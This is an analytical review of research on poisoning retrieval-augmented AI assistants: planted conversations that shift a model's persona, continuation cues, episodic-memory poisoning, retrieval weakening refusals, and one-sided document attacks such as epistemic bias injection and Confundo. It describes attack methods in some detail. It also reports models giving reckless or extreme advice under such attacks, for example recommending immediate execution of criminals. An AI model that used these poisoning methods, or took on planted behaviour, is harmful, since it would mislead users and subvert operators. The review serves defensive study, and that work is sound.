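Examples of normal behaviour also count as evidence, and Berczi and colleagues report that these examples slow the change. They tested how strongly normal answers counteract training, using versions of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on 90 of the facts. In their account, fine-tuning and context add to the same sum of log-odds, so enough normal answers should cancel the training. Normal answers in the context recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14 per cent after five.

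Counter-evidence also had to be in the right format. In a model trained to show the persona only with tags, tagged normal answers cut the identity rate from 60 per cent to zero, but untagged ones raised it to 72 per cent. This suggests that the help company's genuine articles would offset planted conversations best if they also showed an assistant talking to customers, because plain installation instructions contain little evidence about an assistant's character.

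### Whether the model is only playing a part

A reader who tried to repeat the experiment objected in the comments that the model seemed to recognise the setup. After 15 questions and answers, Llama 3.3 70B wrote in one reply that the user seemed to be building a profile of someone. In another, it guessed that the person held traditional views on gender roles, but gave a neutral answer itself. The commenter suspected that the model was following an implied request to play a role, which would make the experiment weaker evidence about how models settle on a persona.

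Berczi replied that the team had seen the same thing and agreed that personas induced in this way are "largely role-play". But the model still adopts the character and often its typical behaviour, much as it does after fine-tuning. Early experiments suggested to the team that fine-tuned personas go deeper.

Later work supports that concession. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, gave models the personas of historical figures, partly through the same kind of biographical questions and answers. A model speaking as Darwin might assert that light travels through an invisible aether. To see whether the model represented such a statement as true, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Examples in the context changed what the models said but hardly changed what they represented as true.

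Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning changed Llama 3.3 70B more deeply than fine-tuning it to play a historical figure did. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in the misaligned model, while the historical figure's false beliefs rose by only 0.05 in the role-playing one. The misaligned model also defended its false claims more often when told that many experts disagreed, doing so 56 per cent of the time compared with 14 per cent for the role-playing model, although the two sets of claims were different.

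In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi and colleagues reached a similar result by asking questions instead of looking inside the model. They scored GPT-4.1 from 0 to 1 on how fully it adopted the identity of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and on how far its behaviour shifted towards harm. With 32 examples in the context, it scored 0.48 for identity but only 0.09 for harmful behaviour. It introduced itself as Lord Voldemort, yet refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. With a system prompt telling it to be Voldemort and answer in character, it scored 0.99 for identity and 0.64 for harmful behaviour. When the prompt gave only the name, the score for harmful behaviour dropped to 0.18.

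That last result works against the attacker, who can supply a character but cannot tell the model to play it without turning the attack back into prompt injection. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, barely changed its behaviour when it read the same kinds of examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training of Claude's character is the likely reason. In the formula, that would mean a much lower *b*.

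Role-play can still do harm. If a model tells a customer that only nervous people test smoke alarms, the advice is just as dangerous when the model's internal representation of fire risk is intact. But a model that plays a part because it thinks the user wants it to needs some sign of that wish. Thirty-two answers in one man's voice are a strong sign, while a customer's question about a laptop gives no such sign. The commenter's version of the experiment put all the questions and answers into a single user message, much as a simple RAG system pastes in its search results. Given the facts in that format, Llama described the man rather than speaking as him, at least in the two replies the commenter quoted.

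Kim and colleagues, by contrast, presented the facts as ordinary turns of conversation, so that the answers looked like the model's own. Bigelow and colleagues did the same with their yes-or-no answers. Most retrieved text isn't written as conversation turns, and a planted transcript can only imitate them. This difference could have a large effect. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), the rate of broad misalignment was 30 percentage points lower when the same harmful financial advice came in documents than when it came as the assistant's own answers.

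## Whether documents have the same effect as examples

That 30-point difference comes from *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, the most direct test so far of whether documents have the same effect as examples. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave a model the same harmful answers, either as examples of how an assistant responds or as documents to consult, and then asked it about a different topic.

### The same eight answers in two forms

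For each test, Liu and colleagues took eight pieces of bad advice, on either risky investments or extreme sports, from data sets that other researchers had made to study emergent misalignment. In the demonstration form, each piece of advice followed the question it answered, under headings for prompt and response. The unrelated test question came last in the same layout, with its response left for the model to fill in. In the document form, the same eight answers appeared without their questions, word for word and in the same order, as snippets to consult. Both forms were plain text in a user message, so even the demonstrations only imitated an assistant's earlier replies.

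The researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject. With each set in each form, they asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, collecting 640 answers per form and subject. Many were open-ended questions about wishes, philosophy or what an AI would do with power.

Another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, judged each answer. It gave a score from 0 to 100 for alignment (*a*) and another for coherence (*h*). The broad misalignment rate over *N* answers is

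$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[h_i \ge 50 \ \text{and}\ a_i < 30\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The coherence condition prevents gibberish from counting as malice. Incoherent answers still count towards *N*, so a form that produces more of them doesn't get a higher rate because of a smaller total.

Two people rated 320 answers to check the judge, without knowing which form had produced each answer. They counted 31 per cent of the answers after finance demonstrations as misaligned, 26 per cent after sports demonstrations, and one answer in 160 after documents. The judge flagged 85 per cent of the answers that the raters counted as misaligned, and the raters agreed with 93 per cent of its flags. Another rater checked 80 answers from the later experiments, deliberately including hard cases. This rater agreed with all 14 of the judge's flags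 and counted 20 more answers as misaligned. All 20 came from conditions in which the prompt told the model to follow the harmful text, so the rates for those conditions are probably too low.

### A gap of 30 points

| Subject of the bad advice | Demonstrations | Documents | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (20 to 41) |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22 to 42) |

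The document rates correspond to four and five misaligned answers out of 640. Demonstrations had the larger effect in all ten sets for both subjects. If the form made no difference, documents and demonstrations would be equally likely to have the larger effect in each set, and the same form would have the larger effect in all ten sets in only 2 of 1,024 cases.

One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home to force complete immersion. After the documents, it said that feeling isolated was normal and suggested learning a few basic phrases.

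Some of the 64 questions were fairly close in subject to the bad advice, so Liu and colleagues removed every question that touched on money, physical risk, health, illegal acts or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35, the demonstrations still produced misaligned answers 28.6 per cent of the time for finance and 31.4 per cent for sports, compared with 1.1 and 1.4 per cent for documents. The demonstrations' effect meets the test for a value shift, because the answers changed on subjects that the examples never mentioned.

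The researchers also tried 35 new questions in four layouts. Demonstrations produced misaligned answers 53 to 68 per cent of the time, partly because these questions were designed to bring out character traits. Documents produced no misaligned answers in seven of the eight combinations of layout and subject. In the eighth, which presented the sports advice as excerpts in a plain-transcript layout, 12 of 105 answers (11.4 per cent) were misaligned. This is the strongest effect that documents had on Gemini without a request to imitate them, and Liu and colleagues do not explain it.

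### What makes the model continue

The documents differ from the examples in several ways. They lack the questions, have a heading that introduces them as documents, and do not end with a blank response. To find out which difference mattered, Liu and colleagues presented one set of finance advice in eight ways and collected 128 answers for each.

| How the eight answers appeared | Broad misalignment rate |
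|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with the next response left blank | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0.0% |
| Documents without the heading | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as bad examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to imitate them | 68.0% |

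The large effects appeared only with a continuation cue, meaning wording or layout that prompts the model to continue the behaviour shown in the context. In the demonstrations, the layout is the cue because the user's question becomes the next item in a series, which the model completes. In the last two rows, the cue is an explicit request. Neither the heading nor the question-and-answer format made much difference.

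A request to imitate is not harmful by itself; the effect required both a bad pattern and a reason to continue it. With the bad advice, the rate was 54.3 per cent for both subjects. When the researchers kept the request but replaced the bad advice with sound advice of the same length, the rate was zero for both.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary obedience could also explain these results, since a model that follows behaviour on request will act well or badly depending on what it is asked to follow. They looked for a mechanism inside a smaller open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and found a direction in its internal activity associated with the combination of harmful text and a request to follow it. But altering the model's activity along that direction changed its behaviour no more clearly than altering it along random directions.

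Another comparison shows that the examples add little once the model has a request to follow. For finance, the rate was 68.8 per cent when the prompt merely described the reckless character, without examples, and 66.4 per cent when it contained documents and a request to imitate them. For sports, the description did somewhat worse than the documents, at 42.2 against 53.9 per cent. An attacker who adds "behave like this" to a planted document is therefore using prompt injection again, gains little from the examples, and again faces filters that look for commands. The request would probably also have less effect in a planted document than it did here, where it was part of the user's own message.

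Without the request, the scornful conversations planted at the help company most resemble the log of an assistant's replies. That log worked 3.9 per cent of the time, a figure that rests on only five answers. If the planted conversations work as often and reach 12 per cent of questions, the best case when the outsider covers 20 topics, they would spoil about one answer in 200. The formula for accumulating evidence gave about one in 30 for the same spread of articles, because it counted every exchange as one of the assistant's own. Even one in 200 may be too high, because the log filled the whole context with eight bad replies, whereas a planted passage might hold four and share the context with genuine articles.

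### Assistant messages and tool results

Since retrieved passages often arrive as tool results, Liu and colleagues also put the harmful answers into real message histories, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the output of tool calls. Only some of the final user messages asked the model to continue the pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of what came before. They tested Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1 on the 35 new questions.

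| Model and subject | Assistant messages | Assistant messages, request to continue | Tool results | Tool results, request to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

When asked to continue the pattern, Gemini did so whether the examples were in its own earlier messages or in tool results. Grok continued it when the examples were in its own messages, but hardly ever when they were in tool results. For instance, when asked how society should treat criminals, Grok recommended executing all of them immediately if the examples were in its own messages. With the examples in tool results, it declined to continue the pattern and talked about rehabilitation. Grok's difference between the two conditions is large but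 not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, because the questions come from only seven groups.

The assistant messages without a request had surprisingly little effect. On the same 35 questions, they moved Gemini at most 4.8 per cent of the time, while the same advice in imitation replies inside a single user message moved it more than half the time. Perhaps a new turn in a properly structured chat returns the model to its trained character, while a block of text ending in a blank prompts it to complete the text. Kim and colleagues did give models a Hitler persona using real turns, but their examples pointed to a famous individual, and they used other models.

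This is mostly bad news for the outsider at the help company. Planted conversations that arrive as tool results would need a request, which the outsider cannot make without issuing a command. On a model like Grok, even the request would probably fail.

### Models that did not follow the examples

Most models Liu and colleagues tested were much less susceptible than Gemini, even to demonstrations. With finance demonstrations, Grok gave misaligned answers 10.9 per cent of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so 6.2 per cent of the time when the demonstrations stated false beliefs and 1.6 per cent with the finance demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers.

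Those three zeros come from a small screening test with 32 answers per condition. If a model's true rate were 10.9 per cent and its answers were independent, the test would miss the effect about one time in 40. At half that rate, it would miss it about one time in six. Opus 4.8 also judged its own answers. The zeros are therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as Gemini's, but they don't rule out a small one.

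Older open models from Alibaba and Mistral mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples, and none behaved consistently worse after demonstrations than after documents. Both forms had some effect in one case, where Qwen3-32B was given 128 pieces of sports advice and gave misaligned answers 9.6 per cent of the time after demonstrations and 7.7 per cent after documents. A search step with k = 5 would return far less text than those 128 pieces, but a long research session could accumulate that much.

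On Gemini, more examples did not make the effect stronger. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned, for one set of examples per subject.

| Number of examples | Finance, demonstrations | Finance, documents | False beliefs, demonstrations | False beliefs, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 39.7% | 0.0% | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |
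| 16 | 27.4% | 0.0% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 0.0% | 15.6% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 14.1% | 0.0% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| 64 | 7.8% | 0.0% | 12.7% | 0.0% |

Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, each further example should make the persona more likely, but here two finance examples had as much effect as eight, and 64 had far less. Refusals became more common in the longer contexts, possibly because Gemini detected the long run of reckless advice and resisted it. But Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples per subject, so they could not separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their content or length. The results for small numbers of examples, at the top of the table, matter more to an attacker, because two planted examples could be enough where a continuation cue exists, and a search step with k = 5 can easily deliver two.

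The study's main tests used eight short pieces of advice, so they provide little evidence about a long planted article that develops a character in detail, or about one that names a character the model already knows. The strong effects come from two models, and the study does not cover newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### With a real search step

In the experiments so far, the researchers placed the harmful text in the context themselves. They also built a searchable collection in which half the passages gave harmful advice and half gave sound advice on the same subjects and of the same length. For each of 24 finance questions and 24 sports questions, a search step returned eight passages. The model then received the same eight passages either as evidence or with a request to follow the behaviour they showed.

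The search step did not favour the harmful passages, which made up 26 per cent of the results for finance and 46 per cent for sports. When the prompt presented the passages as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to on-topic questions 1.0 per cent of the time for finance and 2.6 per cent for sports. When the prompt included a request to follow the passages, the rates rose to 18.8 and 54.5 per cent.

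So without the request, even the on-topic advice stayed safe, although half of this collection was harmful. The outsider's articles make up only 0.2 per cent of the help company's. PoisonedRAG did far better at spreading false answers to factual questions. One likely reason is that a model can recognise reckless advice but often cannot tell that a plausible statement of fact is false. The search step here could also retrieve sound advice on the same subjects, whereas Zou and colleagues' planted texts usually filled nearly all the top search results.

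The effect on unrelated questions was much weaker. For finance, Gemini gave 256 answers to the 64 broad questions when the prompt included the request. The judge discarded 102 as incoherent and rated seven of the remaining 154 (4.5 per cent) as misaligned. Those seven answered only four of the questions, which were about a roof repair, an advance-fee scam, a scuba dive and a software failure. For sports, 11 of 22 scored answers were misaligned, but the true rate could be anywhere between about 13 and 71 per cent. When the prompt presented the passages as evidence, the rate was zero for both subjects, though for finance the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

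### When the application supplies the cue

Even if an attacker cannot add a continuation cue without writing a command, the application may already provide one. Liu and colleagues warn about software that joins tool results and chat turns into one stretch of text. A planted transcript then looks much like the genuine conversation around it, and the user's question may follow as the next item in the series. A model that treats tool results as cautiously as Grok does would lose the label it relies on to recognize them.

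Keeping the role label may not be enough either. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that four open models identified a speaker more by how the text sounded than by its label. Developers also do not always control the labels. In *Function call response should not have a user role*, a thread on Google's developer forum, beetroit complained that the Gemini interface gave tool results the user role and that Gemini 2.0 Flash kept replying to itself. One forum thread is weak evidence, but it shows how tool output can become part of the dialogue.

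Some applications retrieve old conversations so that the model will imitate them, which developers call episodic memory. LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, says that in practice this means putting examples in the prompt. In a common version, described in GraphRAG's *Episodic Memory Graph*, the system stores past questions with their answers, finds the questions most similar to the new one, and gives the model those pairs as examples. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, attacked an agent of this type and found that ten bad records out of 110 accounted for 23 of the 48 retrievals, though they did not measure whether the agent's behaviour changed.

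Suppose the help company saves its solved support tickets and places the five most similar ones before each new question as examples of good replies. If the outsider can get scornful conversations into that store, the company's own software will present them as demonstrations. They contain no command for a filter to find, and demonstrations in this form shifted Gemini about 30 per cent of the time. Genuine tickets might still protect the company, because they would usually fill some of the five places, and Berczi and colleagues found that normal examples slow the change. But Liu and colleagues did not test demonstrations that mix good and bad replies. The company might also be protected if its model ignores such examples, as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did in the small screening test.

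An operator's instructions can also supply the cue. A company that wants a consistent voice might tell its assistant to match the style and approach of the help articles. That is sensible when the articles are genuine, but when they are planted, the instruction resembles the request that raised the rate from zero to 68.0 per cent, and the model has good reason to obey it because it comes from the operator. A narrower instruction, such as one to match the articles' spelling and product names, would give the attacker less to use. Instructions can also lower the rate, and in Liu and colleagues' tests, a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence cut it to zero.

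### Harmless documents can weaken refusals

Retrieval can make a model less safe even when nobody has planted anything. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without any added text and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Meta's Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3 per cent of the time without the paragraphs and 9.2 per cent with them. The rate of unsafe answers changed markedly in eight of the eleven models.

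Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this. Two judge models found no harmful answer in 94.7 per cent of the retrieved sets, yet Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 7.9 per cent of the time with those sets. A single paragraph could change a model's behaviour. In one case, a model turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, models added harmful details from their own knowledge, although the prompt told them to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that summarising sources is too unlike the situations in which developers train models to refuse. These models are now old, and their results varied widely. With safe paragraphs, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6 to 11.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also reports that safety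 scores were lower with retrieval switched on and that extra safety instructions did not reliably restore them.

A more controlled test supports only part of this. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on harmful questions with four kinds of context: none, Wikipedia articles that included the answer, articles on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless articles. Every model's responses were most harmful when the context included the answer. On-topic articles without the answer clearly made responses more harmful only in Qwen-2.5-7B. All five models were safest with random articles, on subjects such as gardening, partly because they replied that the documents did not contain the answer. A long context alone therefore does not make these models misbehave.

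Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that even pages arguing against a harmful act can make a model more willing to help with it. They scored eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 with no page, 1.72 with pages on unrelated subjects, and 2.25 with a page that warned against the act. The rise was under 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini 2 models.

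Averaged over pages of every stance, the score was also higher when the model fetched the page with a tool in response to the harmful request (2.66) than when the same text was already in the prompt (2.47). Nawal and colleagues think that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it by fetching a page. Tool results are therefore not always the safer channel, although Grok was cautious with them.

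In all of these experiments, the user asked for something harmful and the researchers measured whether the model complied. A customer who wants to move a program to a new laptop isn't asking for anything the assistant should refuse. The weakening also depended on the page being relevant to the request, whereas a value shift has to affect subjects the planted text never mentions. An attacker could at most hope to make the assistant less careful about the subject of the planted pages, and only with customers who already want help it should refuse.

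## Shifting the assistant's stance on a topic with slanted documents

Retrieved documents have far more influence over an assistant's conclusions about the subject they cover. For example, an outsider can probably get the assistant to advise against the help company's extended warranty by planting articles that give only the arguments against it.

In *Epistemic Bias Injection*, Wu and Saxena (2025) named this kind of stance shift and gave a way to measure it. Their attacker plants accurate but one-sided passages on a disputed question to crowd opposing passages out of the search results.

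### Measuring a slant

A tester can count false answers, but a slant needs a scale. Wu and Saxena build one from the same kind of vectors that the search step uses. They take several passages that answer one question from different viewpoints and compute the vector $E(d)$ of each. Because the passages all discuss the same question, their vectors should differ mainly in viewpoint. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the direction *u* along which the vectors vary most. This direction is the polarization axis, the main axis of disagreement. The polarization score of any passage *d* is the projection of its vector onto that axis:

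$$\text{PS}(d) = u^{\top} E(d)$$

For vectors of length one, the score lies between −1 and 1. Supporting and opposing passages tend to fall on opposite sides of the average, with neutral ones near it. The bias of a passage or an answer is the shift in its score from a reference text, such as a neutral passage or the answer the model gave before the attack:

$$\Delta\text{PS} = \lvert \text{PS}(d) - \text{PS}(d_{\text{ref}}) \rvert$$

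If a neutral article about warranties scores 0.02 and a planted one scores 0.17, the planted article has a bias of 0.15.

The method needs no human labels, but the direction of greatest variation is not always the direction of disagreement. If half the passages were chatty and half were formal, the axis might measure tone instead. As a check, Wu and Saxena had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate passages about 50 questions on a seven-point scale from support to opposition. The average rank correlation between the ratings and the polarization scores was about 0.9, where 1 would mean the same order. Because the rater was a language model, the check doesn't show how well the scores match human judgement.

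### From slanted passages to slanted answers

The attacker has a language model write eight articles that answer a question from different viewpoints. The attacker then scores them, picks the most extreme one on the preferred side, and has the model write several more with the same stance and strength while keeping to accurate claims. The attacker doesn't need access to the document collection, the search software or the model that will answer. About three quarters of the articles that Wu and Saxena produced this way were both more relevant to the question and more extreme in stance than the genuine passages.

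They tested the attack on 452 open-ended questions with a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages, planting one, five or ten passages per question. The table gives the average shift in the answers' scores as a percentage of their average distance from zero before the attack. "Negative" and "positive" are only labels for the two ends of the axis.

| Planted passages | Share of top five places | DeepSeek-R1 14B, negative | DeepSeek-R1 14B, positive | GPT-4.1, negative | GPT-4.1, positive |
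|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19–20% | 67% | 92% | 40% | 36% |
| 5 | 92–93% | 125% | 203% | 115% | 185% |
| 10 | 97–98% | 132% | 203% | 122% | 201% |

A single planted passage took one of the five places almost every time. Five planted passages filled nearly all of them, and the share held by relevant genuine pages fell from 64 per cent to 6 or 7 per cent. Ten passages had little more effect than five because hardly any places were left. A single passage shifted GPT-4.1, by far the larger model, less than it shifted the smaller one, but five or ten passages shifted both about equally.

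The DeepSeek model's largest shift, 203 per cent, was only about 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, because its answers lay 0.060 from zero on average before the attack. The retrieved passages had shifted by about 0.16, so the answers moved roughly three quarters as far as their sources. Percentages are also a poor guide when comparing test sets. On HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that the researchers had partly rewritten as open-ended ones, the shift reached 454 per cent, but the baseline was so small that the answers moved only about 0.06. Wu and Saxena argue that the attack works best on contested topics, since an attacker will struggle to find accurate material against a settled fact.

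Two features of the test probably enlarge the shift. First, the prompt told the models to think critically and reach their own conclusion instead of summarising the passages. Wu and Saxena treat this instruction as a safeguard that failed, but it also pushes a model to take a side, which an assistant giving an overview would not have to do. Second, the bias formula takes an absolute difference, so it counts ordinary variation between two answers as a shift. This affects the small figures in the first row most.

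### How many answers change sides

In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted the answers on each side rather than using polarization scores, which don't measure how often a user would get different advice. They wrote 210 questions on 42 contested topics and had Claude Opus 4.8 answer from the top five search results. GPT-5-mini then classed each answer as supportive (+1), neutral (0) or opposed (−1). The stance score is the average of these values, so a score of 0.37 means the share of supportive answers is 37 percentage points higher than the share of opposed ones. Without planted documents, the score was +0.043.

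| Planted share of the topic's documents | Supportive documents planted | Opposing documents planted |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

At the highest share, the change in either direction equals about one answer in three moving one step, such as from neutral to supportive, even though planted documents held fewer than two of the five places on average. Models from DeepSeek, Google, Moonshot and Meta also moved in the planted direction. Google's Gemma 4 was the least affected by opposing documents, with a score of −0.095.

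If the help company's 10,000 articles cover 100 topics equally, an outsider who plants 20 articles on warranties would supply 17 per cent of the articles on that topic. By Yang and colleagues' figures, between a quarter and a little over a third of the answers to contested warranty questions might move a step. If the 20 articles were spread over 20 topics, they would make up only 1 per cent of each, far below the lowest share in the test. Reaching that share on all 20 topics would take about 140 articles.

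A RAG system should produce some of this shift. Yang and colleagues told the model to use only the retrieved documents, and a model that obeys will reflect whatever they contain. The problem is which documents were selected, and correcting that helped most. When their software passed on two supportive documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, along with a warning about slanted sources, the scores returned almost to zero. The warning alone, with the original five documents, reduced the slant by only 0.02 to 0.13.

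Including documents from both sides mattered more than keeping planted documents out. When Yang and colleagues planted opposing documents, a standard method that selects for varied content let through slightly fewer of them than the balancing rule did (0.90 against 0.99 per question). But the answers leaned further towards the attacker with the standard method, scoring −0.148 against +0.038 with the balancing rule. The standard method can choose five documents that differ in wording and argument but all take the same side.

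Repetition may also help the attacker. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that paraphrased copies of a claim can override what a model learned in training, and that repeated information can influence a model more than varied information. Ten versions of one argument against warranties might therefore outweigh a few different arguments in favour. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that one-sided arguments shifted models' answers across several ways of presenting the arguments and asking the question.

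### Why fact-checking misses it

Fact-checking may miss a one-sided article because the article need not contain false statements. Wu and Saxena ran their planted passages and the genuine ones through WikiCheck, an automatic checker that compares sentences with Wikipedia. It gave no verdict on about 70 per cent of the sentences in either group. Among the rest, it found support for 73 per cent of the claims in passages planted for one side, 79 per cent for the other, and 63 per cent in the genuine passages. A filter that removed passages with many refuted claims would therefore tend to remove genuine ones first.

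These figures do not prove that the planted passages were true. WikiCheck rejected 37 per cent of the decidable claims in genuine passages, partly because it checks each sentence without the surrounding text. Yang and colleagues have better evidence. Two people examined 252 of their 588 planted documents and, after reviewing the ones that had raised doubts, judged that each of the 252 made claims its sources supported and clearly took one side.

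Even a perfect fact-checker would pass slanted documents, because they mislead by what they omit. To notice the omission, the checker would have to know the arguments on the other side and compare whole sets of documents. More extreme passages shift the answer further but also stand out more from the genuine ones, and Wu and Saxena's own filter, BiasDef, uses this difference.

### Editing documents and training a model to write them

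An attacker who can change existing documents can also use the attack in *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), which edits them to shift the assistant's opinion across many related questions on a topic. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this attack inserts stance-related keywords into the text while limiting the overall changes, then adds short strings that strengthen the effect. At the help company, the attack would suit a partner with permission to revise articles that already rank well.

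Wu and Saxena point out that this attacker needs write access and knowledge of the subject, while theirs needs neither. They also argue that the careful editing makes the passages easier to catch, because they form a tight group that a filter can separate from the others. *Topic-FlipRAG* reports that the defences tested against the attack were insufficient. A related attack, *FlippedRAG* (2025), works on search software whose inner workings are hidden. The attacker builds a copy of the software from its responses to chosen questions, then tunes text against the copy.

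Hu and colleagues doubt that either attack would have much effect in practice, because splitting often breaks up the planted text and users rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected. Confundo addresses both problems by training a small language model to write the planted text. Training rewards text that resembles the question, produces the desired answer, reads fluently and still works for reworded questions. The training software also cuts each text at a random point and scores the better half, so the model learns to write texts that survive splitting.

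The resulting texts are at most 40 tokens long. Hu and colleagues planted one for each question from ProCon, a collection of public controversies. Their system used passages of 128 tokens and retrieved the top three. Without planted text, 6 per cent of the answers from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, were negative in tone. With Confundo the figure rose to 60 per cent, compared with at most 10 per cent for Topic-FlipRAG and FlippedRAG.

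The comparison shows how much splitting can weaken an attack, but the 60 per cent figure measures the tone of the answers. A sentiment classifier labelled them, and an answer that supports a ban may sound negative because it lists the harms. Confundo's training also rewards texts for their effect, regardless of whether they are true, so fact-checking could catch some texts that Wu and Saxena's method would have kept accurate.

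### Slant without an attacker

Documents can be slanted even if nobody planted them for an assistant to find. Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, studied 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19, some promoting disputed treatments such as hydroxychloroquine and others in line with official health guidance. They looked for groups of words that tend to occur together and interpreted each group as a discourse, a characteristic way of writing about the subject. They used this analysis to choose six sets of five articles. Four models then answered questions with and without retrieved passages from the matching set.

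With retrieval, the answers became more similar in meaning to the articles for five of the six sets, with average similarity rising by 0.01 to 0.10 (for example, from 0.73 to 0.83). Similarity did not change for the sixth set. This is weak evidence of a stance shift, because the prompt told the models to use only the retrieved text, and an answer drawn from an article will share its subject and vocabulary even if it takes no side. One of the six sets was also mainly about the pandemic's effects on mental health, which is not a position on treatments.

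Salari and colleagues also tried a prompt that described the discourse and told the model to reflect it. With this prompt, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash switched from rejecting hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin to calling the combination promising, even without retrieved articles. But the prompt is an instruction, which an outsider could give only through prompt injection.

There is also evidence that retrieval can reduce bias. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, gave Llama-3-8B sentences with a missing word and compared the probabilities of a stereotyped word and one that defied the stereotype. The bias score is

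$$\max\{0,\ \log P(\text{stereotyped}) - \log P(\text{counter-stereotyped})\}$$

The average bias score was 2.72 without retrieval and about 2.3 with five passages from Wikipedia or general web text. With natural logarithms, these scores mean the stereotyped word was about 15 times as likely without retrieval and about 10 times as likely with it. Bias fell in nine of ten categories, all except socio-economic status.

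Parihar and Cheng think that varied outside text counteracts stereotypes the model learned in training. Distraction might explain part of the fall, since any extra text could make the model less certain of either word. The benefit also depended on the prompt and the model. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, retrieval raised the score from 2.77 to about 3.5, and Mistral-7B gave mixed results on the same sentences. Still, ordinary text from a broad collection often moved the model away from a prejudice, so retrieval does not inherently push a model toward or away from one. An attacker has to change the balance of the retrieved text, which is harder when the collection is broad and balanced.

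### From a stance to a character

Suppose the outsider writes 20 accurate but one-sided articles that all lean against caution. One argues that extended warranties rarely pay for themselves, another that frequent backups waste time, and another that most security alerts are false alarms. These articles could make the assistant seem generally careless while changing only its answers on the topics they cover, just as planted conversations spread over many topics could.

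The stances would change the assistant's character only if the model inferred a general attitude from them and adopted it. This is unlikely because the search step usually returns passages on one topic, so the model seldom reads the warranty and backup articles together. An article is also better evidence of its author's attitude than of the assistant's. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini eight pieces of reckless advice as documents, fewer than 1 per cent of its answers to the broad questions were misaligned.

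No published experiment appears to have planted accurate, one-sided documents and then measured answers on topics the documents do not mention. Wu and Saxena, Yang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Salari and colleagues all asked about the topics of their documents. Even that work is recent, and *MillStone* (2025) notes that earlier research on models' political and ethical stances had not measured the effect of arguments in the context.

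Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They had six models read long texts by or about political and historical figures, up to 80,000 words at a time, and then answer 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics. A single text is unlikely to discuss all of these subjects. After reading, xAI's Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2 per cent of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4 on 18.4 per cent and GPT-5 on 13.5 per cent.

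Much of that change had no consistent direction. Claude's share of conservative answers rose by only 4.5 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by the same amount after progressive ones. Its other changes cancelled out, as they would if they came from ordinary variation between answers.

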